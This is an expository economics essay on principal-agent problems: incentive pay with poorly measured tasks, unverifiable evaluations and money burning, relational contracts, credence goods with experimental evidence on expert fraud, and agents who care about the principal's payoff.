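Under **flat pay**, the client loses whatever extra effort a bonus would have produced, and the distortion may remain. Kaarbøe and Olsen observe that a teacher on a fixed salary can still have reason to teach to the test, if good scores persuade the school that she is talented and so lead to a raise or a better class. They show that an employer can sometimes gain by committing to promote on verifiable results alone, because people then stop working to impress her in ways she doesn't value. However, the employer will then sometimes promote the less able candidate.

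The principal can instead let the agent keep the part of the outcome that nobody can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to fast food, where chains owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A manager of a company restaurant typically had no explicit incentives tied to sales or profit. A franchisee kept at least 90 per cent of sales and also gained or lost with the restaurant's long-run value, so strong rewards for this month's sales were less likely to make him neglect that value. This remedy works only if the agent can afford the asset and bear its risk.

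**Separating the tasks** lets the principal pay strongly for one without drawing effort away from the other. The client could pay one person a bonus to count passers-by and another a salary to read leases. When many small tasks are divided between two people, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that one person should get all the hardest to measure and the other all the easiest, even if the two are equally able. They also find that no task should be shared, because a second person responsible for it would also bear its risk. Corts (2007) disputes this, showing that it is sometimes optimal to share poorly measured tasks among several agents.

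Some work can't be divided between two people. A production-line worker can trade care for speed in a single movement, and a manager who allocates a budget between profit and pollution control is making a single decision. For such work, *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) proposes hiring someone who cares more than the firm does about the badly measured outcome. The firm can then tie pay strongly to profit and rely on the manager's convictions to protect the other outcome. This might explain why companies that advertise their environmental commitments hire chief executives who share them but tie so little of their pay to environmental results, a practice that critics have called window dressing. Hiring such a manager benefits the firm only when the manager knows things the board doesn't and one outcome can be measured much better than the other. The board must also be able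 to tell a candidate's real convictions from those he professes at interview, which seems to me the harder condition to meet in practice.

**Restricting what the agent may do** makes the alternatives to the principal's task less attractive. Suppose an hour of the analyst's work is worth 60 to the client, and t hours on a sideline earn him 100t − 10t². If she pays him 40 for each hour's worth of results, he spends 3 hours on the sideline. Those hours earn him 210 but would be worth only 180 to her, so both can gain if she allows the sideline and lowers his salary. If poor measurement limits his rate to 10, he spends 4.5 hours on it. Those hours earn him about 248 but would be worth 270 to her, so she should forbid it. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that weak incentives should go with strict rules, and they see bureaucracy as a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure.

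Some evidence on sales forces fits this. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. Holmström adds that the employees earned fixed wages and could not sell other firms' products, while the independents lived on commission and could. But the same pattern would arise if firms employed salespeople to protect customers' goodwill, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the restrictions. Rules also do little to stop a worker from dividing his time badly within the job. The client can forbid the analyst's sideline, but requiring him to read the leases carefully adds nothing if she can't check whether he did.

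**Subjective judgement** can cover what the formula leaves out. Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer known for its piece rates, paid about half of a worker's compensation as a bonus based on the supervisor's view of his cooperation, innovation and dependability. A worker can't take a supervisor's opinion to court, so he has to rely on the firm's promise to pay such a bonus. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found that better objective measures can make the relationship more valuable, which gives the firm less reason to break that promise and can lead it to put more weight on supervisors' opinions.

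## Outcomes the parties see but no court can verify

A *subjective evaluation* is a judgement of the agent's performance that no outsider can check. It can be about something as precise as a shop's earnings. The client already owns one shop, and if it shares a till and a stockroom with the second, she may know what the second earns, but no judge could separate the accounts. Bester and Münster (2013) mention this difficulty for any principal who runs several businesses in *Subjective Evaluation versus Public Information*.

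Suppose the contract promises the analyst 169 after a success and 64 after a failure, and the payment depends on which outcome the client reports. After a success, she can save 105 by reporting a failure. This creates a second moral hazard, this time for the client. The analyst anticipates this and expects 64 whatever happens, which gives him a utility of 8 even if he does no fieldwork, so he refuses the job.

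### Making the lie worthless

If one report cost the client less than another, she would always make the cheaper one, so every report must cost her the same. But the analyst must receive less after a failure, or he has no reason to work. Both conditions can hold only if the money she withholds from him goes to a third party or disappears, which economists call *money burning*. According to *Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations* (Lang, 2023), Malcomson and Carmichael noticed the need for such payments in the 1980s. In *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, MacLeod (2003) added money burning to the standard model and worked out the best contract.

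In the worked example, the client pays 169 whatever the outcome, so she gains nothing by lying about it. The analyst receives all of it after a success and 64 after a failure, when the other 105 goes elsewhere. His fees are the same as before, so he does the fieldwork. The client keeps 240 − 169 = 71 on average, compared with 92 when a court could verify the outcome. The loss of 21 is the 105 multiplied by the one-in-five chance of failure.

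She still prefers this to a flat fee and low effort, which would leave her 20. If a success were worth only 200, she would gain 12 on average with a verifiable outcome. Without one, she would lose 9 on average, so she would not open the shop.

The loss disappears if the client can sell the withheld money in advance. In *Module 6* of his lecture notes, Georgiadis considers an outsider who pays up front for the right to collect whatever the agent doesn't receive. Here the claim is worth 0.2 × 105 = 21, which brings the client back to 92. But the outsider profits whenever the client reports a failure. The client is indifferent between the two reports, so a small bribe from the outsider would be enough to make her report a thriving shop as a failure.

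### Why only the worst result lowers the fee

The difference between verifiable and unverifiable outcomes is easier to see when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose the shop can earn 0, 200 or 300, and its average earnings are still 240 with high effort and 120 with low effort.

| Shop earns | Probability, high effort | Probability, low effort | Best fee if a court can verify | Best fee if only the client knows |
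|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 60 | 56 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 144 | 156 |
| 300 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 162 | 156 |

When a court can verify the outcome, the analyst's fee rises with each higher result, because each is better evidence of effort than the one below it. When only the client knows the result, she pays 156 whatever it is, and the analyst receives the full amount unless the shop earns nothing.

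The client gets the most incentive per unit of lost utility by withholding pay after the worst result, because that result has the highest probability under low effort relative to high. Suppose she starts from the top fee and withholds one unit of utility after a single result. If she withholds it when the shop earns 0, the analyst loses 0.1 on average if he works and 0.5 if he slacks. His incentive to work grows by 0.4, and she has to raise the top fee to make up the 0.1. If she withholds it when the shop earns 200, he loses 0.3 on average either way, so she has to make up 0.3 without increasing his incentive to work. Georgiadis proves that the worst result gives the most incentive with any number of results, provided that the likelihood ratio rises with the outcome.

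It is also not worth paying extra for the best result. A higher fee when the shop earns 300 would raise what the client pays after every report, and she would have to burn the difference whenever the shop earned less.

MacLeod's best contract therefore has more compressed pay than the standard one. Most workers under it would earn the same amount, and a few would earn much less. He also concludes that workers whose bosses are prejudiced against them end up with both lower pay and lower performance, so a researcher who compares workers of equal performance may underestimate the discrimination.

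### When the agent has his own view of the result

So far the analyst has had to take the client's word about the outcome. If he can see for himself that the shop is full, his opinion can help keep her honest.

MacLeod and Tan (2016), in a second paper titled *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, describe an *authority contract*, in which the principal reports first and the agent's pay depends only on her report. The agent then gives his own view, which is used only to punish her if she has lied. In the example, a client who reports a failure pays the analyst 64. If he disagrees, he still gets 64, but she must also pay a fine to an outsider. He can't raise his own pay by objecting, so he has no reason to object falsely. If both see the result perfectly, any fine above 105 stops her from lying, so she never pays it and keeps the full 92.

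If the analyst is sometimes mistaken, honest reports will occasionally cost her a fine. Let r be the chance that his view is right. A lie after a success saves 105 and brings a fine with probability r, so the fine must be at least 105/r. After a true failure, she pays it with probability 1 − r. Her average loss is therefore

0.2 × (1 − r) × 105/r = 21(1 − r)/r.

When r is 0.9, this comes to 2.3. At 0.5 his opinion is worthless, and the loss is 21, the same as under money burning. Lang concludes that managers have a reason to explain their objectives to employees even when the job has only one task. An employee who understands what the firm wants can judge his own work better, which makes it cheaper to motivate his manager to evaluate him properly.

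The formula also applies to a consultant whose verdict a court can see. Suppose he is right 75 per cent of the time, and the client has to report before he does. Fining the client whenever she reports a failure and he disagrees costs her 7 on average, so she keeps 85 before paying him. She would have kept only 73.25 if she had based the analyst's fee directly on his verdict, because his errors would then have affected the analyst's pay. In Bester and Münster's model, too, the agent's wage can depend on the principal's report alone, and the public signal is still valuable because it helps to keep that report truthful. Chen, Chen and Ho (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited*, likewise find that a risk-averse agent's pay should depend only on what the principal observes when she has the more precise information.

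An authority contract relies heavily on the honesty of an agent who has nothing at stake. The analyst gets 64 whether or not he objects, so resentment or a small side payment could decide what he says. He could also threaten to dispute an honest report unless the client paid him to keep quiet.

The agent can instead report first, in what MacLeod and Tan call a *sales contract*. His own information then affects his pay, so he too may have reason to lie. They have in mind expert agents such as physicians and financial advisers, and find these contracts much more complex to design. A client who never learns the outcome may have no alternative to a sales contract.

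### Promises that future business makes credible

The client may not need a fine if she plans to open more shops. A *relational contract* is an agreement that the parties keep because breaking it would cost them future business. *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs, 2005) traces the idea to papers by Bull in 1987 and by MacLeod and Malcomson in 1989, which studied performance that both parties can see but no court can check.

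Suppose the client and the analyst expect to work together on one shop after another, and both see how each shop does. A court enforces a salary of 64. The other 105 is a bonus that the client promises to pay after a success. If she ever fails to pay it, the analyst will never again believe such a promise, and they will go back to the flat fee and low effort.

While she keeps her word, she makes 92 on each shop. After breaking it, she makes 20, so a saving of 105 today costs her 72 on every later shop. Let δ be the value to her today of a dollar that she will receive when the next shop comes round. It is lower if she is impatient, if the next shop is far off or if there may not be one. The future losses add up to 72(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), and she pays the bonus if

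δ/(1 − δ) × 72 ≥ 105.

This requires δ to be at least about 0.59. If shops come a year apart and the interest rate is 5 per cent, the promise is credible as long as the chance of opening each further shop is at least 62 per cent.

The threshold depends heavily on what the client could do after breaking her word.

| What follows a broken promise | Client's gain per shop | Lowest δ that makes the bonus credible |
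|---|---|---|
| The two never deal again | 0 | 0.53 |
| Flat fee, low effort | 20 | 0.59 |
| Money burning | 71 | 0.83 |
| Fee based on a test that is right 75% of the time | 73.25 | 0.85 |
| Fee based on a test that is right 90% of the time | 88.5 | 0.97 |

A good test makes the analyst less dependent on the client's honesty, but it also gives the client less reason to stay honest. If the 90 per cent test is available, she would lose only 3.5 per shop by breaking her promise, ignoring the cost of the test. Baker and colleagues prove that if objective measures are close enough to perfect, no agreement based on trust is feasible, because the firm would still do too well after breaking its word. In the cases mentioned earlier, by contrast, better measures strengthen trust.

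The analyst has to know roughly how good the client's alternatives are. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) studies a principal who keeps the value of her alternatives private. If she has the bargaining power, she wants to make them look worse than they are, so that the agent believes her promise of a large bonus, which she can then refuse to pay. At a δ of 0.7, for example, a client whose only alternative appeared to be the flat fee would seem trustworthy, but if she secretly had the 75 per cent test, she would keep the 105.

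Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, notes that almost all contracts combine outside enforcement with self-enforcement, as this one does with its salary and bonus. The calculation leaves out clients who would pay the bonus because they thought it fair.

### When only the principal sees the result

The threat of losing future business deters a client from cheating only if the person she hired can tell that she has cheated. Fuchs gives the example of an analyst who prepares a research report for his boss. Both can count the pages, but only the boss knows how useful she finds it. If she says the report was disappointing and withholds the bonus, he can't tell whether she is lying.

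Fuchs shows that some value must then be lost whenever the result is bad, even if both parties are risk neutral. But repeated work can reduce the loss if the principal waits before sharing her opinions.

Suppose the analyst is risk neutral, fieldwork costs him 44 in money per shop, and the client hires him for three shops. For one shop, she would have to burn 44/0.4 = 110 of his pay after a failure, at an average loss of 22, so evaluating the three shops separately would cost her 66 on average. She can instead say nothing until the end and burn 2,750 if all three shops have failed. Slacking on one shop raises the chance of three failures from 0.008 to 0.024, which costs him 44 on average, just enough to make him work. The average loss is 0.008 × 2,750 = 22, the same as for one shop.

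She has to stay silent because if she told him that the first shop had succeeded, he would know that the penalty could no longer happen and would stop working.

Threatening to burn $2.75 million over shops worth $300,000 each is impractical, and the sum grows with every shop added to the series. If the relationship has no fixed end, the client can instead threaten to dismiss the analyst, which would destroy everything the two would have gained by continuing. Fuchs shows that it is then enough to consider contracts under which the agent works every period for a constant wage, with no bonuses and no feedback until the principal fires him. The decision to fire him depends on his whole record, so a series of short contracts can't replace the long one.

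Levin studied the same problem in 2003, but considered only contracts in which the principal reveals her opinion every period. Fuchs shows that such contracts generally waste value, especially when the parties are patient. If the principal instead reviews the agent's work at fixed intervals, and the intervals lengthen as the parties become more patient, the loss per period shrinks towards zero.

Fuchs compares his result with survey figures in which only 5 per cent of workers report commissions or piece rates and 25 per cent report bonuses based on subjective measures. These figures only weakly support his model. The model explains why most workers have no bonus, but it doesn't explain why a quarter have subjective bonuses, which his contracts don't use.

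His contracts may also be fragile. *Robust Relational Contracts with Subjective Performance Evaluation*, by Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman, adds small random shocks to the parties' payoffs and shows that the existing constructions no longer work and that no equilibrium remains in which the agent always exerts effort. A principal who is indifferent between keeping and firing someone will follow any rule, but the slightest private reason to prefer one over the other will override the rule. Some effort becomes possible again if both parties announce their views simultaneously at the end of each period.

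### Why people so rarely burn money

Contracts that send part of an employee's pay to a third party are hard to find. One example, which Bester and Münster take from Fuchs, is that some baseball teams fine their players and give the money to charity.

One reason may be that the parties would renegotiate. As Lang points out, once the client has reported a failure, she and the analyst both want to stop the 105 from going to the outsider. If they cancel the contract and split the 105 equally, she pays 116.5 instead of 169, and he gets 116.5 instead of 64. But then she gains by reporting a failure whatever the outcome. The analyst, who expects 116.5 whatever he does, takes the job and spends two afternoons with the map.

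Money burning is rare and easy to undo, but defenders of the theory argue that it still applies to real organisations because they achieve the same effect by other means.

**Dismissal.** Bester and Münster argue that ending a project deters false reports of failure better than burning money does, because it costs the principal more when the agent has done well. Suppose the client can tell after a month whether the shop will succeed, and the contract obliges her to close it if she reports a failure. Closing a failed shop costs her nothing. Closing a successful one would lose her 300 to save 105, so she tells the truth and keeps the full 92. If she had already collected four-fifths of the profit by then, closing a successful shop would lose her only 60. To remove the gain from lying, she would have to burn another 45 after each failure, and she would keep 83.

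They compare this with the up-or-out contracts that Kahn and Huberman studied in 1988, in which a firm must either promote an employee to a high wage or let him go. Calling a valuable employee a failure would hurt the firm, because it would lose him. This seems the most convincing of the replies, since dismissals are common and leave a record that a court can check. MacLeod had concluded that the best contract need not include the right to dismiss. The two results are compatible, because dismissal can be cheaper than the alternative even when it is unnecessary.

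MacLeod presented money burning as shorthand for prolonged conflict within an organisation or the end of a valuable working relationship. An employee who gets a bad review may sulk, complain or do the minimum, and a manager who expects this has a reason not to give one unfairly. But in the basic model the employee must react this way to every bad review, including the honest ones, and the damage must match what the manager saved by giving it. This interpretation is also difficult to test, because almost any workplace quarrel could count as money burning.

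**Bonus pools.** With more than one agent, the principal can take money from one and give it to another. Suppose the client hires two analysts for two shops and sets aside about 301 for both. If the shops do equally well, each analyst gets about 151. If only one shop succeeds, its analyst gets 253 and the other gets 48. The client pays the same total whatever she reports, and these payments are just enough to make each analyst work if the other does. She keeps 89 per shop, compared with 71 when she burns money.

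However, two analysts who both slack still share the full pool. Each would then have an expected utility of 11.9 instead of 10, and neither would gain by being the only one to work. The client also has no financial reason to give the larger share to the right person.

A larger workforce makes the pool more efficient, because the share of people who do well becomes more predictable. Zabojnik (2011), in *Subjective Evaluations with Performance Feedback*, finds that a firm with very many workers can achieve fully efficient incentives by committing to a *forced distribution*, which fixes in advance how many people get each rating. With few workers, a forced distribution helps only if the firm's verifiable measure is poor.

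**Randomness.** Lang proposes making the agent's pay uncertain after a bad report. The client could pay the analyst 169 after a success. After a failure, she could give him a 38 per cent chance of 446 and otherwise nothing. The gamble also costs her 169 on average, but he values it no more than a certain 64. The scheme involves no outsider, and she still keeps 71. The parties must draw the lottery as soon as she reports, because before the draw both would prefer to settle for a sure sum. After the draw, whoever won will refuse to renegotiate.

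Lang has stock options and unpredictable arbitration in mind as examples of a contract that pays most for a lucky failure, although such a contract looks stranger than money burning. The scheme depends on the agent being more risk-averse than the principal.

**Justifying evaluations.** In *Communicating Subjective Evaluations* (Lang 2014), the manager can spend time explaining her evaluation, which limits how far she can lie. For example, if a client has praised an analyst at a consulting firm and the partners tell him that the client complained, he knows that they made it up. Lang finds that a manager should justify only poor evaluations, because an employee who gets the top wage has no reason to suspect that the manager has cheated him.

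The client bears the cost of an explanation only after a failure, so a cost of 20 reduces her average gain from 92 to 88. An explanation is better than burning money as long as it costs less than 105. No court can tell whether the analyst received an explanation, so the contract has to rely on him to say.

When there are several levels of performance, the manager has less to explain if he pays one high wage for all the good ones. Many employees then get top ratings, and their pay varies less than their performance. Lang argues that the best available contract can produce this pattern, so two common responses to it may be mistakes: training supervisors and imposing compulsory rating curves, like those Jack Welch championed at General Electric. Firms often blame the pattern on lenient supervisors, who would also produce it, so the ratings alone can't show which explanation is right. Lang's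 model also has only one employee, so it can't rule out the benefit that Zabojnik finds in committing to a fixed distribution of ratings across many employees.

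## Outcomes that only the agent can judge

When the client's delivery van breaks down, a mechanic tells her it needs a new gearbox. He fits one, and the van runs. She can see that it runs and could prove it to a judge, but she will never know whether an hour's adjustment would have fixed it too. Unless she knows what a gearbox looks like, she can't be sure he replaced it.

Economists call such a service a *credence good*, because the buyer has to take its quality or necessity on trust even after receiving it. The term comes from *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). A buyer can judge clothes by inspecting them and wine by drinking it, but can never be sure about many repairs, medical treatments and pieces of advice. Emons (1997) points out in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that new brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones needed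 replacing. A toothache doesn't prove that the dentist neglected something, since the tooth may have been sound at the last check-up.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways to cheat such a buyer. *Undertreatment* is a repair too small to cure the fault. *Overtreatment* is a bigger repair than the fault requires. *Overcharging* is billing for a bigger repair than the mechanic carried out. Undertreatment and overtreatment waste work and parts. Overcharging only moves money from the buyer to the mechanic, at least until she becomes so wary that she puts off her next repair.

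### Paying the agent for what he reports

Suppose only the analyst could ever judge whether the shop's site was good. If the client offers him 169 for reporting a good site and 64 for reporting a bad one, he will report a good one whatever he finds. His utility is then 13 if he spends two afternoons with the map and 11 if he does the fieldwork, so he skips the fieldwork, and the client pays 169 for a venture worth 120 on average.

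No other schedule based on his report does better. Let w(m) be the fee for report m, and let w* be the highest fee on the list. Whatever he has found, he sends the report that pays w*, so his utility is

u(w*) − v(e).

Effort affects the agent's payoff only as a cost, so he chooses the least effort. Requiring a longer report doesn't change this if he can still write whichever one pays best. If the fee is a lottery, he picks the report with the lottery he likes most. Burning money could keep the client's reports honest, but it doesn't help here because the agent makes the report and is also the one whose pay has to vary.

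The proof assumes that the agent loses nothing by lying, that nobody checks the report, and that the report affects only the fee. The last assumption often fails in repair work, because a mechanic who says the van needs a gearbox may then have to fit one.

The advantage of flat pay is that an adviser who earns the same whatever he says has no financial reason to lie. The client can therefore get honest advice from him if he already knows the answer, but she can't get him to work to find it.

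### Prices that make honest advice pay

Suppose the van is equally likely to have a minor fault, which costs the mechanic $200 to fix, or a major one, which costs him $600. The major repair fixes either fault, but the minor repair fixes only the minor one. A working van is worth $1,000 to the client. The mechanic posts his prices in advance and learns which fault it is when he inspects the van. For now, assume the client can verify which repair he did, perhaps by asking for the old parts, but has no claim against him if the van still won't start.

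| Price of minor, major repair | His profit on minor, major | What he does | His average profit | Client's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600, $1,000 | $400, $400 | The repair the van needs | $400 | $200 |
| $600, $800 | $400, $200 | Always the minor repair | $400 | −$100 |
| $400, $900 | $200, $300 | Always the major repair | $300 | $100 |

In the first row the two repairs have *equal mark-ups*: price exceeds cost by the same amount for both. The mechanic therefore gains nothing by misleading the client, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent expert does the right repair. In the second row he undertreats half his customers, and in the third he overtreats half of them.

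The mechanic has a reason to post equal mark-ups, because the client can tell from his prices what he will do. She would pay at most $500 for a minor repair that works half the time, earning him $300, and at most $1,000 for a major repair done automatically, earning him $400. For honest service she would pay $1,000 on average, so he could charge $800 and $1,200 and earn $600. She would have to commit before the diagnosis, since afterwards she would refuse to pay $1,200 for a van worth $1,000. If several mechanics compete, prices fall to $200 and $600, and the mark-ups remain equal at zero.

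Now suppose she can't tell which repair he did. At prices of $600 and $1,000, he would do the minor repair every time and bill for the major one. If the law holds him liable for a van that doesn't run, he has to fix the fault, but he still bills $1,000 either way, which leaves her with no gain. A single price of $800 solves this. He gains nothing by lying about the repair, and he doesn't fit an unnecessary gearbox because it would cost him $400 and earn him nothing.

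| The client can | Fraud she still has to fear | Prices that make honesty pay |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the repair | Undertreatment, overtreatment | $600 and $1,000 |
| Hold him liable for a van that doesn't run | Overcharging | $800 for either |
| Do both | Overtreatment | $600 and $1,000, $700 and $900, or $800 for either |
| Do neither | Undertreatment, overcharging | None |

In the last case the client expects a minor repair at the higher price, so she will pay no more than $500. If she and the mechanic could each gain $160 by not dealing with each other, she would pay at most $340 and he would want at least $360, so the van would stay broken.

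The single price also requires customers to stay with the mechanic who made the diagnosis. Suppose mechanics are liable, compete with one another and charge $400 for either repair, which is their average cost. Each diagnosis costs the customer $50 in time, so she spends $450 in all. A rival can offer the minor repair alone for $250. If she tries him first and goes to an ordinary garage when the fault is major, she spends $400 on average. But the ordinary garages then get only major faults and have to charge $600. Even after competition lowers the price of a minor repair to $200, she spends $475 on average, because half the time she needs two diagnoses. When customers can verify the repair, garages can keep each price close to its own cost, so a rival can't draw customers away by offering only minor repairs.

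Dulleck and Kerschbamer's result also requires customers to be alike, or mechanics to have no market power. *Too Much or Too Little?* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov, 2023) shows that a seller who faces different kinds of customer may give them different amounts of advice. If the customers differ mainly in how likely they are to need the major repair, some get more repair than they need.

Two other assumptions seem harder to defend. One is that the client knows the mechanic's costs, which she needs to know to tell whether the mark-ups are equal. The other is that diagnosis takes no effort. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set this effort aside as less specific to these markets, but it is the original problem of this theory. Suppose a proper look at the van costs the mechanic $50. Equal mark-ups are a flat fee on top of cost, and like any flat fee they don't reward effort. He earns $400 whichever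 repair he does, so he saves the $50 and guesses. Liability works better here. At a single price of $800, he earns $350 on average if he looks, but only $300 if he tries the minor repair on every van and does the major one when it fails.

### A test with 936 students

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested the framework in a laboratory with the same numbers, in points. Repairs cost the seller 2 or 6, a cure was worth 10 to the customer, and anyone who didn't trade got 1.6. They had 936 students play 16 versions of the market, with and without liability, verifiability, competition and the chance to recognise a seller from earlier rounds. Each group had four sellers and four customers and played for 16 rounds. The table covers the versions in which customers could neither choose their seller nor recognise one from earlier rounds.

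| | Neither safeguard | Verifiable treatment | Liability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Share of attainable gain | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Undertreatment, when the fault was major | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Overcharging, when the seller could bill a higher price | 88% | Impossible | 75% | Impossible |

Liability worked as predicted, but verifiability had almost no effect. Only about 4 per cent of the price lists in the verifiable market had equal mark-ups, and about 95 per cent made the minor repair more profitable. The most common list charged 6 for the minor repair and 8 for the major one, which would have split the gains equally if sellers had been honest.

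Even when sellers posted prices with equal mark-ups, they overtreated 40 per cent of the customers who had a minor fault. Dulleck and colleagues attribute this to feelings about fairness. At prices of 4 for a minor repair and 8 for a major one, for example, a seller earns 2 either way. A customer with a minor fault gets 6 from the right repair but only 2 from an unnecessary major one, so a seller who dislikes earning less than the customer can make their payoffs equal at no cost to himself. When an incentive only makes the agent indifferent, his other preferences determine what he does.

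Other sellers were more honest than the theory predicts. With no safeguard, 27 per cent of them did the right repair in every round. Letting customers recognise sellers raised trade in that market from 45 to 63 per cent, but undertreatment stayed about the same, so the extra trust mainly benefited the sellers. Competition lowered prices by about two points on average but didn't improve the service in the market with no safeguard, where undertreatment was 73 per cent.

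The success of liability is a limited guide to outcomes that only the agent can judge, because the software simply prevented sellers from undertreating. A real court would have to establish that the treatment had failed and that the expert was to blame. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of pain, which a patient feels but can't prove, and might invent in order to sue. Blame can be hard to establish even for a van, which may run for a month after a poor repair and then break down for an unrelated reason.

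### Creating information

**Second opinions** make it risky to exaggerate. Suppose mechanics are liable and charge $300 for a minor repair and $600 for a major one, and customers can't tell which they got. A mechanic earns $100 from an honest minor repair, but $400 if he bills it as a major one and the customer agrees. Exaggerating therefore pays unless at least three customers in four would go elsewhere. But customers will bear the cost of another visit only if exaggeration is fairly common, so some of it survives. Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that this pattern arises only if mechanics' freedom to set prices is limited in some way. Without such a limit, some garages specialise in minor repairs, and customers whose faults turn out to be major pay for two diagnoses.

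The second mechanic must also have different interests from the first. If both earn more by replacing gearboxes, both may recommend a replacement, and their agreement is poor evidence that the van needs one. Asking someone who won't get the job is safer.

**Separating diagnosis from treatment** applies the same idea to the first opinion. A doctor who neither sells drugs nor is paid by the pharmacy gains nothing by prescribing too many. In Japan, where many doctors dispense the drugs they prescribe, Toshiaki Iizuka found that their prescriptions responded to the mark-up. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) also cites Laurence Baker's study of Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people, which found that doctors outside radiology ordered many more MRI scans once they had bought a scanner and could bill for the scans.

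Separating diagnosis from treatment is expensive when the expert has to take apart an engine or operate on a patient to make the diagnosis. It can also sacrifice health benefits, since Christopher Afendulis and Daniel Kessler found that combining diagnosis and treatment of coronary artery disease raised costs but in some conditions improved patients' health. Even with separation, a diagnostician paid a flat fee has no financial reason to look carefully.

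**Comparing independent reports**, an approach known as peer prediction, can supply that reason even if the client never learns the truth. Suppose two inspectors examine the van separately. An inspector who looks properly, at a cost of $16, is right 90 per cent of the time, and one who doesn't look can only guess. They agree 82 per cent of the time if both look, but only half the time if one guesses. A bonus of $50 each for agreeing is therefore just enough to make each inspector look, provided he expects the other to look and report honestly.

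It is also enough to make them collude. If both always say "major" without looking, each collects $50, while honest work earns an average of $25 after costs. They can coordinate without meeting if there is an obvious answer for both to choose.

Shared mistakes are as damaging as collusion. When the inspectors' errors are independent, both are wrong in 1.2 per cent of the cases where they agree. If both rely on the same faulty handset, they always agree and are wrong 10 per cent of the time.

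The bonus must also depend on how common each fault is. If only one van in twenty has a major fault, an inspector who thinks he has found one should still expect a 64 per cent chance that his colleague will report a minor fault. If the inspectors earn the same bonus for agreeing on either fault, he would therefore report a minor fault too. Tripling the bonus for agreeing on a major fault would give him a reason to report what he found.

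**Random audits** pay someone to find out the truth about a sample of jobs. If overbilling gains the mechanic $400 and exposure costs him $2,000, checking one bill in five is enough to deter him, by the same calculation as for rare checks on a shop's earnings. This assumes that the auditor is competent, that the mechanic can't bribe him, and that the evidence still exists. An auditor can examine an old gearbox a week later, but a dentist who drills a healthy tooth destroys the evidence that it was healthy, so an audit for overtreatment has to come before the treatment. If the auditor also wrongly condemns one in twenty of the honest bills he checks, the scheme costs an honest mechanic an average of $20 a job, which he will add to his prices.

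The client can avoid relying on another expert's judgement by presenting a case whose answer she already knows. She might loosen a cable herself and take the van in. This works only if the mechanic can't tell a test from an ordinary job.

### How often experts cheat

Researchers have used such tests to measure fraud. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a Swiss experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues in which one patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists. Fifty of them, or 27.8 per cent, recommended treatment. The researchers counted every recommendation as fraud, although some dentists may have made honest mistakes. But the rate was higher when the patient appeared to have low social and economic status, which honest error alone wouldn't explain.

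Computer repairs provide a cleaner test of the financial motive. According to Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016), undercover customers took computers with the same faulty memory module to 61 Austrian shops and followed the same script, except that half said they had insurance. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, who ran the experiment, report that the average bill was about €70 without insurance and more than 80 per cent higher with it. Since the fault was the same, differences in the work required can't explain the gap. Most of the fraud was billing for hours nobody had worked, though some shops also replaced working parts. Insured customers have less reason to question the bill, and the insurer wasn't in the shop to question it for them.

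Fraud rates vary considerably by trade and type of fraud. Balafoutas and colleagues studied taxi rides and found that about 45 per cent of drivers took at least a short detour, while 11 per cent charged more than the correct fare for the distance they drove. Henry Schneider found that more than half of the repairs in his undercover visits to car mechanics were unnecessary. In India, Anagol and colleagues sent people to ask agents for advice on life insurance, and as few as 5 per cent of the recommendations were suitable. The agents tended to recommend products that paid them a higher commission.

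These experiments measure cheating in cases where the researchers knew the right answer. In ordinary practice the expert may be unsure of it, which makes fraud harder to separate from caution. *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2020) added uncertain diagnosis to the theory, and *The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services* (Liu, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) also studies experts' ability to diagnose. An expert who is liable for doing too little and unsure of his diagnosis has a reason to recommend the larger treatment even if he means to be honest.

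## Agents whose utility depends on the principal's

Some sellers in the credence-goods experiment did the right repair every time, though they could have earned more by cheating. The standard model leaves such people out. An analyst who wants the client's shop to do well has a reason to do the fieldwork whatever his fee depends on, so the client might not need to see the outcome. But some ways of caring about another person's fortunes make an agent more expensive to motivate.

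### Kinds of concern

*Moral Hazard and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Itoh, 2003) sets out the main forms of interdependent utility. An *altruist* adds a fixed fraction of the other person's payoff to his own, and a *spiteful* person subtracts one. An *inequity-averse* person dislikes any gap between the two payoffs, feeling envy when he is behind and guilt when he is ahead. A *status seeker* also dislikes being behind but enjoys being ahead.

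Attachment to the task itself is a separate case because it does not depend on the other person's payoff. The table shows how the analyst reacts when the client's profit rises slightly and his own pay stays the same.

| Analyst | If the client is richer than he is | If the client is poorer than he is |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Altruistic | Pleased | Pleased |
| Spiteful | Displeased | Displeased |
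| Inequity averse | Displeased | Pleased |
| Status seeking | Displeased | Displeased |
| Attached to the task | Indifferent | Indifferent |

Spite and status seeking look the same here, but a spiteful analyst values a raise only for the money, while a status seeker also enjoys the improvement in his position relative to the client.

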